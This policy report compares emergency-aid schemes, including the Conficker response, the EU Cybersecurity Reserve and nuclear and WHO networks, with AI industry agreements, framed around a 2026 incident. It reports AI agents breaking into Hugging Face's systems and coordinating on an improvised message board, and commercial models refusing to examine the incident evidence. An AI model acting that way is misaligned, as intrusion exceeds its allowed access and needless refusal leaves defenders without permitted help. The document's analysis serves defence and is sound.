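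Minnesota treats its National Guard as a last resort. A city or other local body calls a state duty officer, the Guard's operations center or the state technology agency, and the request goes up to the governor's office. The Guard can help only if civil resources have run out, the help is not available commercially, the loss of a public service threatens health, safety or welfare, and the Guard can do the job better than any other agency. Although the Guard says a public body on a fixed budget may find the commercial test easy to meet, a large AI developer would probably fail it.

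The team served on state active duty, which normally means that the governor commands, the state pays and the state's liability rules apply. Four full-time staff in a separate coordination office handled communication between the city, state and federal agencies, arranged supplies and wrote a review afterward. The office also keeps laptops, forensic software, network-monitoring devices and cellular internet connections ready. Unlike a mutual aid partner, St. Paul has no duty to send anyone in return.

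Minnesota has only about 50 Guard members in its cyber forces, and 90 percent of them have full-time civilian jobs, mostly in companies or government. Specialized training takes seven months to two years, so the state could not add many people quickly. Calling up a bank's security engineer also takes that engineer away from the bank, which may be facing the same attackers. The state first activated these forces in St. Paul, eight years after it set up its cyber protection unit. Other states had done so earlier, including Louisiana, which used its Guard after ransomware hit several school districts in 2019.

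Some states also organize civilian volunteers. Serving Every Ohioan's *Should I report a ransomware attack?* directs victims to the volunteer Ohio Cyber Reserve and to a security adviser, who can talk them through the steps but may not enter their network. Michigan has had a similar volunteer corps since 2013. A 2017 Michigan law requires the volunteers to accept confidentiality terms and protects them from most lawsuits over their work, so a town does not have to negotiate either point while its systems are down. There is little public data on how often these groups deploy.

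### The Conficker Working Group

Utilities and Guard units help one victim at a time, but the Conficker worm had infected millions of computers by early 2009. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to send the machines new orders. Researchers also worked out the method, so they could register the names first.

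At first, a small company called Support Intelligence did much of this with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that the company was registering 500 names a day, enough for two versions of the worm, when it asked ICANN for financial relief in late January 2009. ICANN, which employed Piscitello, is the nonprofit body that coordinates the domain name system. A few months earlier, the security firm FireEye had used the same method against another network of infected computers and had to give up after about two weeks because it couldn't keep paying. This time ICANN waived its fees, and the registries, the organizations that manage endings such as .com and .org, agreed to block the names themselves. Many of those involved met in early February at a conference in Atlanta on the security of the domain system. Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group nine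 days after the conference began.

The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over more than 100 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach all the registries. Some of ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to people without authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order, but the list of names changed daily, so even one day's delay could make the block fail. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most registries still cooperated, and no major update got through on April 1.

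The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members. About a dozen core members decided by consensus, led first by a Microsoft employee and later by one from the registry company Neustar. They could not give orders, because anyone who disliked an assignment could quit. Many members worked unpaid on nights and weekends, and some registries later complained about their costs.

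Secrecy depended largely on members knowing each other. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, and some worried the worm's author might be reading it. By then the group had begun to split into smaller teams with separate lists. It stored data about infected computers at Georgia Tech, a university that competing security companies regarded as neutral, and controlled access through agreements. Liability was less settled, and members were uneasy about antitrust law. The group blocked a few legitimate websites by mistake, but restored them promptly when the owners complained.

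All but one of those who discussed it considered the group at least a qualified success at keeping the author from launching a major attack, though they were judging their own work. In March the group missed two or three domain names (the review gives both figures), which helped the author move nearly a million machines to the newer version. Those machines could pass updates to each other without contacting any domain, and in April they received software that tricked people into buying fake antivirus protection. So the blocking mostly worked against the older versions, but the author, or someone the author dealt with, could still use the newer one. The Rendon Group also says the author may not have tried very hard.

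Members were much harsher about the clean-up, and one called it an "absolute failure". At least five million computers remained infected a year after the worm appeared. The group had no authority over the machines' owners and contacted internet service providers mostly through personal connections. It also got little help from the US government. Members of US-CERT, the national response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, about six weeks after it started, and several participants felt that the group shared information with the government but got none back.

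Many of the recommendations were about how to keep the work going. Members wished they had planned for a longer effort, and several wanted two or three paid staff to check the daily lists. One thought that Zeus, another family of malicious software, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

ICANN turned one of its ad hoc favors into a standing procedure. A registry that acts against a security threat can now request a temporary waiver of contract terms that hinder its response, even after it has acted. Piscitello thought such formal arrangements should supplement voluntary ones, not replace them, because some people and registries would take part only informally.

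### What AI companies could copy, and what they lack

AI companies could most easily copy the utilities' network of coordinators, which would have given Hugging Face the contacts it lacked in July. A victim that didn't know whose agent it was dealing with could ask every member at once, as the utilities can. The coordinators would need to answer on weekends and have the authority to pause an agent.

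The confidentiality agreement would also carry over with some changes. AI developers would want to keep the exception that lets helpers protect their own systems, and would probably add a ban on using what they learn to train models or plan products. Liability protection is harder to carry over. States could protect their helpers by passing the compact into law, but two companies can't waive the rights of a customer who is not a party to their contract. A cloud provider could instead write emergency suspensions into its customer terms beforehand, much as ICANN now has a procedure for setting aside its own terms.

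A company could copy St. Paul's early warning to the National Guard at almost no cost by alerting likely helpers while it is still deciding whether to ask for help. The equivalent of Minnesota's stock of ready equipment would be an open-weight model already running on reserved computers, for investigators whose commercial models refuse to process the evidence.

Cloud and inference providers could follow the example of the Conficker response by working from a shared list while each company acts only on its own systems. They would also need a neutral place to keep the data and a fast way to reinstate customers they had suspended by mistake.

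The most obvious difference between AI developers and electric utilities is competition. Most electric companies have a territory to themselves, so they lose no customers by helping a neighbor, and regulators often let them recover storm costs through their rates. AI developers sell to the same customers and recruit the same engineers. Rival antivirus companies worked together against the Conficker worm, which suggests that competitors can cooperate, but that threat came from an outsider. A control incident would start at one of the competitors, which would have to let its rivals examine its mistakes.

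The state schemes depend on a governor responsible for a territory. An AI agent running on rented servers in several countries may do serious damage without creating a local emergency anywhere, and the agent's developer would struggle to argue that it had exhausted all commercial options for help.

The Conficker group also had an unusually convenient target, because every domain name belonged to a registry that could block it, ICANN could contact nearly all the registries, and the defenders could calculate the next day's names in advance. Defenders would have no such list for an AI agent that copied itself between providers, and no organization coordinates all the companies that rent out computing power. Blocking accounts would do little against copies on private machines, just as blocking domains did little once Conficker's machines could update each other.

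## How do countries send each other emergency help?

Minnesota's governor could send the National Guard to St. Paul because the Guard and the city belong to the same state. When help comes from another country, two governments have to agree, and the helpers may have no legal standing where they work. Governments have dealt with this in different ways. The European Union pays private security firms to stand by, and a few groups of states lend each other government experts. Treaties have covered nuclear accidents since 1986. For disease outbreaks, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of institutions that lend specialists.

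### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is expert time that the EU buys from security firms in advance. Its legal basis is the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), in force since February 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in charge of running the Reserve under an agreement it announced in *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 private firms in the Reserve.

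Suppose that criminals shut down a port in Belgium. The port can't apply for help itself, so Belgium's national CERT or cyber crisis authority has to apply on its behalf. The only other eligible applicants are the equivalent authorities of certain non-EU countries and CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions. Belgium must first do what it can with its own resources, then send its request to ENISA through a single national contact point. The request describes the victim, the likely impact, any risk to other member states, the help Belgium wants, and what responders have already tried.

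ENISA has at most 48 hours to reply to a request for help. If several countries ask at the same time, ENISA and the Commission rank the requests by criteria such as severity, the importance of the victim and the risk of spread across borders. If requests rank equally, a member state takes priority over an EU institution or a non-EU country.

If the answer is yes, a firm signs an agreement, based on an ENISA template, with the Belgian authority and sometimes also with the port. The agreement must cover liability, which matters to the firm because the Cyber Solidarity Act frees the Commission, ENISA and the Belgian authority from contractual liability for damage that the firm's work does to third parties. The firm then helps to contain the attack and begin the recovery. Belgium must report on the results and lessons within two months of the end of the mission.

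The confidentiality terms are stricter than those of the American utilities, which may use what they learn to protect their own systems. Under the EU rules, everyone involved may use and share information only as far as their tasks under the Act require. A firm that found a new attack tool at the port would apparently have to pass on the warning through official channels, even if its other clients were in danger.

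Two networks support this process, mainly by sharing information. In the CSIRTs network, national CERTs exchange technical details. EU-CyCLONe, the European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network, connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state and keep ministers informed. Belgium must tell the CSIRTs network and, where appropriate, EU-CyCLONe about its request, but ENISA decides on it. Groups of member states that monitor threats together must also use the two networks to give governments and the Commission early warning of a possible large-scale incident.

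ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) puts use of the CSIRTs network's platform at 81.3 percent and of EU-CyCLONe's at 63.4 percent, against a target of more than 60 percent. The networks also held five joint sessions instead of the planned two. Officials who already talk to each other should be able to find the right person in an emergency, which Hugging Face could not do in July 2026. But these measures of activity give little indication of how quickly the networks would act. ENISA was also still drafting its procedure for reviewing major incidents afterward.

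### What the Reserve can afford and whom it covers

The EU has budgeted €36 million for the Reserve for 2025 to 2027, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). That is about €12 million a year, or less than half a million euros per member state. If we assume an expert costs €2,000 a day, the full €36 million would pay for 18,000 days of work, or 100 people working for six months. This might cover several serious attacks but probably not a common-cause incident in most member states at once. In a year with few incidents, the firms can convert unused days into training or exercises.

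ENISA has up to 48 hours to reply to a request, though it may well answer faster. That limit doesn't cover how soon the firms start work. They must be able to start "within a short timeframe", which the Act does not define. If a government had requested help from the Reserve on the Saturday afternoon when OpenAI's agents were taking over Hugging Face's systems, ENISA could have met its deadline by replying on Monday afternoon. By about then, Hugging Face had cut the agents off by itself. The problem may get worse. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports ENISA's warning that AI is shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a weakness.

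The rules on who can receive and provide help are also poorly suited to AI incidents. Member states may use the Reserve only for victims in sectors that EU law lists as critical. The list includes cloud and data-center providers but does not name AI developers. Each firm that applies to provide help is checked for whether EU governments or nationals control it. Firms under foreign control can join only if the Reserve would otherwise lack the necessary expertise and the security risk is proportionate. Several leading frontier developers are American, so the people who best understand a misbehaving agent would probably not be in the Reserve.

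The Reserve resembles a retainer with security firms that many governments share. It isn't strictly mutual aid, because the member states don't lend each other staff. But the Cyber Solidarity Act does provide grants for a member state that sends technical help to another. In justified cases, these grants can cover costs from before the application, so a government could send its team before applying.

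### Moldova, Ukraine and the Reserve's record so far

A non-EU country can use the Reserve only if it takes part in the Digital Europe Programme, the EU fund that pays for the Reserve, and its agreement with the EU mentions the Reserve. At least once a year, the Commission checks that the country is keeping to the agreement, has prepared for attacks itself, and that helping it fits the EU's foreign and security policy. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, can authorize support for up to a year at a time. The country may ask for help when it can't handle an attack on its own. The Commission must reply without undue delay, but the 48-hour limit does not apply.

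Moldova was the first to pass these tests. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* authorized support on July 14, 2025, citing Russian attacks on the country's infrastructure and elections. The EU sent experts from the Reserve before the parliamentary election of September 28. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso, citing Politico, reported that this was the first deployment under the Act. In *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova’s 2025 Elections*, Pup regards it as a turning point in the EU's cyber diplomacy, partly because the United States had stopped funding several security projects in Moldova.

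It is hard to tell what the experts achieved. On election day, attackers flooded Moldovan websites with traffic, and the authorities responded by blocking an entire hosting platform, which took about 4,000 sites offline. The attack might have done more harm without the Reserve, but there is no public account of who did what. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* that ENISA told Agence Europe it could not disclose details of the services or their users. This secrecy protects victims, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the scheme works.

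Ukraine gained access to the Reserve on June 15, 2026, four weeks after the date on the draft decision. Moldova's renewal also took four weeks. The Commission sent its *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) to the Council on June 12, and the Council adopted the decision on July 10. The new authorization began on July 15, the day after the old one expired. Four weeks is reasonable for approving access in advance, but a country that first applied during an attack would have to manage without the Reserve.

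The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks* quotes Natalia Tkachuk, a Ukrainian security official, saying Ukraine is "no longer merely a recipient" of help. Ukrainian agencies already share what they know about Russian hacking techniques, and Tkachuk hopes Ukrainian companies will eventually join the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve as providers. After years of Russian attacks, these companies may have more practical experience than many of the Reserve's current providers.

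The Reserve was also tested in an exercise on June 10 and 11, 2026, when European officials dealt with simulated attacks on ports and railways. Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise* describes this as the Reserve's first test of this kind. Participants had to follow ENISA's procedure for requesting responders, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. An exercise can reveal a wrong phone number or a confusing form, but it is a weaker test of whether 47 firms with other clients would have enough people free in a real crisis.

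By early December 2026, Moldova appeared to be the only country where officials had publicly confirmed a deployment of the Reserve. In November, an AI-assisted cyberattack forced the European Commission to take some of its services offline, as Arghire (2026) reports in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach. CERT-EU could have requested help from the Reserve on the Commission's behalf, but it is unclear whether it did.

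### Improvised help for Costa Rica and Albania

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, then moved on to other public bodies. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and traders went back to paper forms. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on May 8, the day he took office. At the end of May another group, Hive, hit the public health service, which disconnected its digital patient records. Some of the finance ministry's main systems stayed offline until June.

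The first foreign help was mostly software and advice. In April, Spain's national cryptologic center provided microCLAUDIA, a tool that protects individual computers by making ransomware act as if it had already infected them. The United States, Israel and Microsoft also gave technical support. On May 6 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, which might help the police but would not restore Costa Rica's tax system. The largest contribution, $25 million from the United States to strengthen the country's cyber defenses, came in March 2023, about eleven months after the first attack.

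On July 15, 2022, hackers working for the Iranian state attacked Albanian government systems. They encrypted some files and tried to destroy others, and the government took its online public services offline. It soon brought in Microsoft's incident response team to lead an investigation. The FBI also helped, and on September 7 the White House said American officials had been on the ground for weeks. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran the same day. A few days later, a second attack disrupted the police's border computer system, even though foreign responders were in the country.

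US Cyber Command, the military's cyber branch, later sent a team to search Albanian networks for further signs of the intruders and announced in March 2023 that it had finished. The search was necessary because, according to the FBI and CISA, the attackers had first entered the government's network about 14 months before the July attack, so restoring the damaged machines alone might have left the attackers other ways back in.

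Albania and Costa Rica both got substantial help without a standing scheme like the Reserve, but they depended heavily on American goodwill and on one software company. Albania was a NATO ally under attack from an American adversary, and Costa Rica had long been on friendly terms with the United States. A country with neither advantage might have waited longer. Spain was able to help Costa Rica without reducing its own protection, because it lent a copy of a program.

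### Smaller groups of governments

The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are closer to mutual aid than the Reserve. Participating states supply government experts to joint teams through a Lithuanian-led project in the EU's framework for defense cooperation. The states activated a team for Ukraine on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion. L24.lt's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment* describes a mission to Moldova in which experts from eight countries learned the government's systems, tested them for weaknesses and watched for attacks during an election. Much of this was preparation, which is easier to schedule than an emergency response and gives the visiting experts time to learn the host's network.

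NATO launched its Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability in July 2023. An ally that suffers a serious cyberattack can ask for help, and other allies can offer experts or tools, mostly remotely. Participation is voluntary, and NATO has published little about how often allies have used it. Remote help can begin sooner than a physical deployment, but the host has to give foreign responders access to its network while it is still trying to remove the attackers.

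Ukraine and ten donor governments set up the Tallinn Mechanism in December 2023 to match Ukraine's civilian cyber needs with equipment, training and money. It serves only Ukraine and is meant mostly for support over months and years. A country that expects repeated attacks may get more from such a program than from emergency visits, but it would have to find donors willing to keep paying.

### Nuclear accidents

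Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government made no public statement until April 28, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the radioactivity. This failure to warn led member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, to adopt two nuclear treaties five months after the accident. Each now has more than 120 parties.

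The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident deals only with warnings. If a release of radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people there, a state must immediately notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and any other information it has that could help them limit the harm. The duty also covers accidents at privately owned plants under the state's jurisdiction.

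The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, sets the terms for help. A country can ask any other party or the IAEA, even if the accident started somewhere else. Those it asks must decide promptly and say what they can offer, but they are free to refuse. The treaty then provides default terms, which apply unless the two sides agree on something different:

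- The country that asked has overall command on its territory. The helpers' own leader keeps immediate control of their people and equipment.
- The helper may work for free or ask for reimbursement, and should take into account the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. It can waive the bill later.
- The host must let helpers and their equipment in and out. Helpers have immunity from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do in the course of their duties, and they pay no local taxes on that work.
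- If the helpers cause injury or damage, the host can't sue them and must deal with claims from others. It also compensates the helping side for its own dead, injured or lost equipment. The exception is willful misconduct.
- Both sides keep confidential information secret and use it only for the mission.

A state may opt out of the treaty's clauses on immunity and liability when it joins, and some have. Even so, the treaty settles in advance many questions that the American utilities' agreement leaves to the parties.

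The IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET) is a register of the help countries are prepared to offer. Roughly 40 countries have registered, with teams that can, for example, survey radiation, recover a lost radioactive source or treat patients. Some teams would travel, and others would analyze data or samples at home. When a request arrives, the IAEA's emergency center looks for a match, and the parties draw up a plan for the mission covering its tasks, costs and command. Each government still decides whether to provide the help it has registered.

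Georgia, for example, received such help before the register took its present form. In December 2001, three men collecting firewood near the village of Lia found two metal objects hot enough to melt the snow around them, and used them to keep warm overnight. The objects contained strontium-90 and came from old Soviet generators. Georgia requested help through the IAEA in January 2002, and experts went there to plan the recovery. In early February, Georgian workers took turns of about 40 seconds near the sources to move them into a shielded container. Hospitals in France and Russia treated the two worst-injured men, one of whom died in 2004.

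The recovery took about a month from the request. That was acceptable because the objects stayed where they were and the authorities could keep people away. A harmful program on a network might have spread a long way in that time.

### Disease outbreaks

The WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) dates from 2000 and relies less on law and more on established practice. Its more than 250 members are institutions, including public health agencies, laboratories, universities and aid organizations. When a country needs outside specialists, a small team at the WHO's headquarters in Geneva tells members what kind of people it is looking for. Members propose candidates, and the WHO chooses whom to send. The affected country's health ministry remains in charge.

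Members do not promise a fixed number of people. The home institution typically keeps paying the expert's salary, while the WHO covers travel and living costs. Experts usually work under a WHO contract, so the WHO's existing legal arrangements with the host country give them some protection, and their institutions do not have to negotiate separate ones.

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease, was an early test of the network, which sent about 115 experts from 17 countries to affected places. The WHO also linked 11 laboratories in nine countries, which compared samples and results almost daily and identified the virus within about a month. The laboratories normally competed for discoveries and publications, but they cooperated on SARS, much as rival antivirus companies did against Conficker.

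Warnings come under a separate set of rules, the International Health Regulations. A government has 24 hours to notify the WHO once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, which is useful when a government may not have noticed a hazard or may not want to report it. The WHO asks the government to confirm the report, and the government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

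### What does not carry over to private software

| | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Assistance convention and RANET | GOARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a decision | 48 hours at most for members and EU bodies | "Promptly" | No fixed limit |
| What stands ready | Expert days from 47 firms | Registered national teams, which governments may withhold | Specialists whom institutions may release |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The helper or the host, by agreement | Usually the WHO and the home institution |
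| Legal cover | A contract for each mission | Immunity and protection from claims, unless a state has opted out | WHO contracts and agreements |

Of the three, only the Reserve has a deadline in hours for decisions about help, and only the Reserve has bought people's time in advance. The nuclear treaty offers the best legal protection. GOARN has none of these advantages, but it has far more practice, and its members know each other. An arrangement for AI incidents could in principle combine these strengths. Software could also arrive faster than people and equipment, as Spain's tool did in Costa Rica.

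The nuclear duty to warn would be harder to copy. Governments license and inspect nuclear plants, including the many private ones, so they know where the hazard is and usually whom to call. Neighboring countries can also detect a release on their own territory, as Sweden did. In the Hugging Face incident, all the evidence was on company servers, so a government could have passed on a warning only after a company had noticed the problem and reported it. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but they can only report those they have noticed.

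AI incidents also differ in what a government can lend. Nuclear teams and public health specialists mostly work for governments or institutions close to them, and they bring their skills to the place where the harm is. Suppose an American developer's AI agent broke into the computer systems of hospitals in Costa Rica. The US government could send investigators, but the developer would have the agent's records and the means to stop it. Unless the two governments had an agreement about AI incidents, Costa Rica would have to rely on the developer to cooperate or on American law allowing someone to order it to. The most useful help might be for an engineer at the developer to shut down the agent, which none of the three schemes would arrange.

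The protection from lawsuits would also need to change. It makes sense for a neighbor who had nothing to do with the accident, but in a control incident, the company best able to help may also be the one the victim wants to sue. If the host had to protect it from every claim, the company would escape responsibility for the original breach. Without any protection, its lawyers might tell the engineers to say as little as possible. A treaty could perhaps protect the company from claims over honest mistakes made during the emergency work but not from claims over the breach itself, though the two would be hard to separate if a rushed shutdown made the damage worse.

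Confidentiality is also more sensitive in cyber incidents than in radiation emergencies, where a visiting team mostly learns about radiation. A visiting cyber team may find unpatched weaknesses that its own government's spies would like to use, and a promise to use them only for the mission would be hard to check. A government might therefore turn down help from a capable country it does not fully trust.

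Finally, the SARS laboratories could share samples of the virus and study them independently. Investigators in many countries could do much the same with an open-weight model, but they would need the developer's permission to study a closed one. The developer might be reluctant to let foreign officials or competitors examine its most valuable product during an emergency.

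## What have AI and cloud companies agreed to do for one another?

AI and cloud companies have mostly agreed to exchange warnings, give away software and check their own models. None of the industry's published agreements obliges one developer to send responders or computing power to another. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the most useful helper may be an engineer at the company that developed the agent. No treaty would send that engineer, but companies could promise each other such help directly.

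The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information, and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance publish security tools. Akrites is a shared team that repairs open-source software. In the White House accord, six companies promised to control and audit their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI let selected defenders use models that they restrict for everyone else. Cloud providers can suspend customers under their ordinary contracts.

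| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they commit | Help for a company under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's six members | Information | Warnings, for members |
| Akrites, June 2026 | 19 founders, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI | Engineers, expertise, money | Fixes for open-source flaws |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, July 2026 | More than 120 organizations | Tools; a draft would add reports | Free software |
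| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX | Controls and audits of their own models | None |
| Defender access programs | Anthropic or OpenAI, and those they admit | Use of restricted models | A model, if the developer agrees |
| Cloud providers' contracts | Each provider and its customers | Nothing to other providers | Suspension, if the provider agrees |

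### Warnings between developers

The Forum's agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The second is threats, such as a group trying to steal a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include skill at hacking, knowledge useful for biological weapons, and the ability to act autonomously. When OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026, they could probably have shared this with the other members under the third category.

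The agreement, which the member companies signed, is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical systems around it to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum has described the terms but does not appear to have published the full text, so it is unclear whether a member ever has to pass on a particular warning, or how soon.

Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. One is incident response, but this covers only improving response plans in advance. None of the nine purposes covers helping a victim outside the Forum. Hugging Face is not a member, so a member that recognized the July attackers from shared information might have had to ask permission before telling the company. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the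 first year, without giving examples, and plans to bring in more developers.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum advised organizations to name their responders, write down their procedures and get to know outside helpers before an incident. It also warned that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The advice is sound, but the brief expects the affected developer to lead the response. In an incident two months later, the affected company was Hugging Face, and the developer didn't know it was involved.

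### Free tools and a draft duty to report

NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), the alliance aims to give defenders open tools that they can trust and control. The main example in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* is that commercial models refused to examine Hugging Face's evidence. NVIDIA also asks governments not to restrict open models. It has a commercial interest in this because companies that run their own models need chips, but the example is still fair.

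The alliance had more than 120 members by August 4, when Amazon joined, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Members include Microsoft, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, SpaceX's AI business, and two companies involved in the July incident, Hugging Face and JFrog. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the published list, although Google's security subsidiary Wiz is. A victim therefore couldn't rely on the alliance to reach the developers of many of the most capable agents.

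Members contribute software rather than staff. Perplexity's Numbat records what agents do on laptops and can stop them. Uber has published parts of the system it uses to link agents' prompts to their later actions in more than 200,000 sessions a day. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits what an agent can access. These tools are free and available without a request, and the lender gives up nothing by sharing them, as with the program Spain lent Costa Rica. But many of them work only if the victim installed them before the incident. For example, Numbat can't record what an agent did before Numbat was installed.

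The alliance has also drafted rules for reporting incidents, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a confidential way to learn from failures, modeled partly on NASA's reporting system for aviation. Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects something is wrong. They would also report some near-misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines:

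- Tell affected organizations as soon as possible.
- Send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- Publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also have to preserve prompts, tool calls and the credentials an agent used, because investigators would need them. A developer would have to report an incident even if it said its agent had mistaken the target for a simulation.

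If SAFE had existed in May and OpenAI had been a member, the message board might have counted as a near-miss. OpenAI's report would then have been due around the beginning of June, nearly six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Other companies might have learned what to look for, but Hugging Face would not have learned from a confidential report about a message board that it was a target. SAFE would analyze incidents and recommend safeguards, but the proposal includes no team of responders and no legal protection for companies that disclose embarrassing facts. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he said so the week the draft came out, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member.

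### Engineers for open-source software

Akrites comes closer to mutual aid because its founders have promised engineers, along with security expertise and money. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced it on June 25. The founders include three rival frontier developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the largest cloud providers and two big banks.

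AI models can now find serious flaws in a large program within minutes, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't repair them nearly as fast. Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said that under 5 percent of recently confirmed flaws had been fixed. In the past, several companies might report the same flaw separately or send conflicting repairs. Under Akrites, a single response team handles the reports, works out a repair with the maintainer, and helps operators of critical systems install it before attackers can use the flaw. The team also steps in when important software has no active maintainer.

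Akrites has some of the parts of a mutual aid agreement. The maintainers keep control of their projects, the reports stay confidential, and a fund run by the Linux Foundation provides the initial money. But the founders' announcement gives no number of engineers or hours, so the size of the pledge is unclear. A company also can't call on Akrites to remove an intruder from its network. The company would benefit only if the intruder had used a flaw in open-source software, and everyone else running that software would benefit too.

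Rivals may have been willing to join because they all depend on the same code, so an engineer who repairs it also protects their own employer. But an engineer whom OpenAI lent to Anthropic for an emergency would mostly be protecting a competitor, and would see its systems.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, it concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

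1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They should also keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

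All four apply to a company's own models. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle is reasonable for preventing incidents, but it doesn't settle what a company owes others after its controls fail. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could exchange emergency contacts at those meetings, though the accord doesn't include this.

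The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and the text leaves open turning it into law later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the largest cloud providers, so even if the accord had included an emergency clause, it would not have covered many of the computers on which an agent might be running.

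In December the signatories agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

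The audits could still reduce the need for help. An auditor who had seen OpenAI's security alerts in June might have asked why the staff let a flagged test continue. The new internal teams could also take calls from victims.

### Borrowing a restricted model

Defender access works like a loan of equipment. The developer usually runs the model on computers it owns or rents, so the borrowing team also gets the computing power but must supply its own investigators. The team must also send its evidence to another company. Hugging Face avoided this in July by running an open-weight model itself.

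Anthropic made the best-known loan of this kind in April 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the company withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns because it was so good at finding software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. These credits pay for computing, so Anthropic was in effect lending computing power to some of its competitors. But the partners were supposed to look for flaws before attackers did. Anthropic chose the participants, and a company under attack had no right to join.

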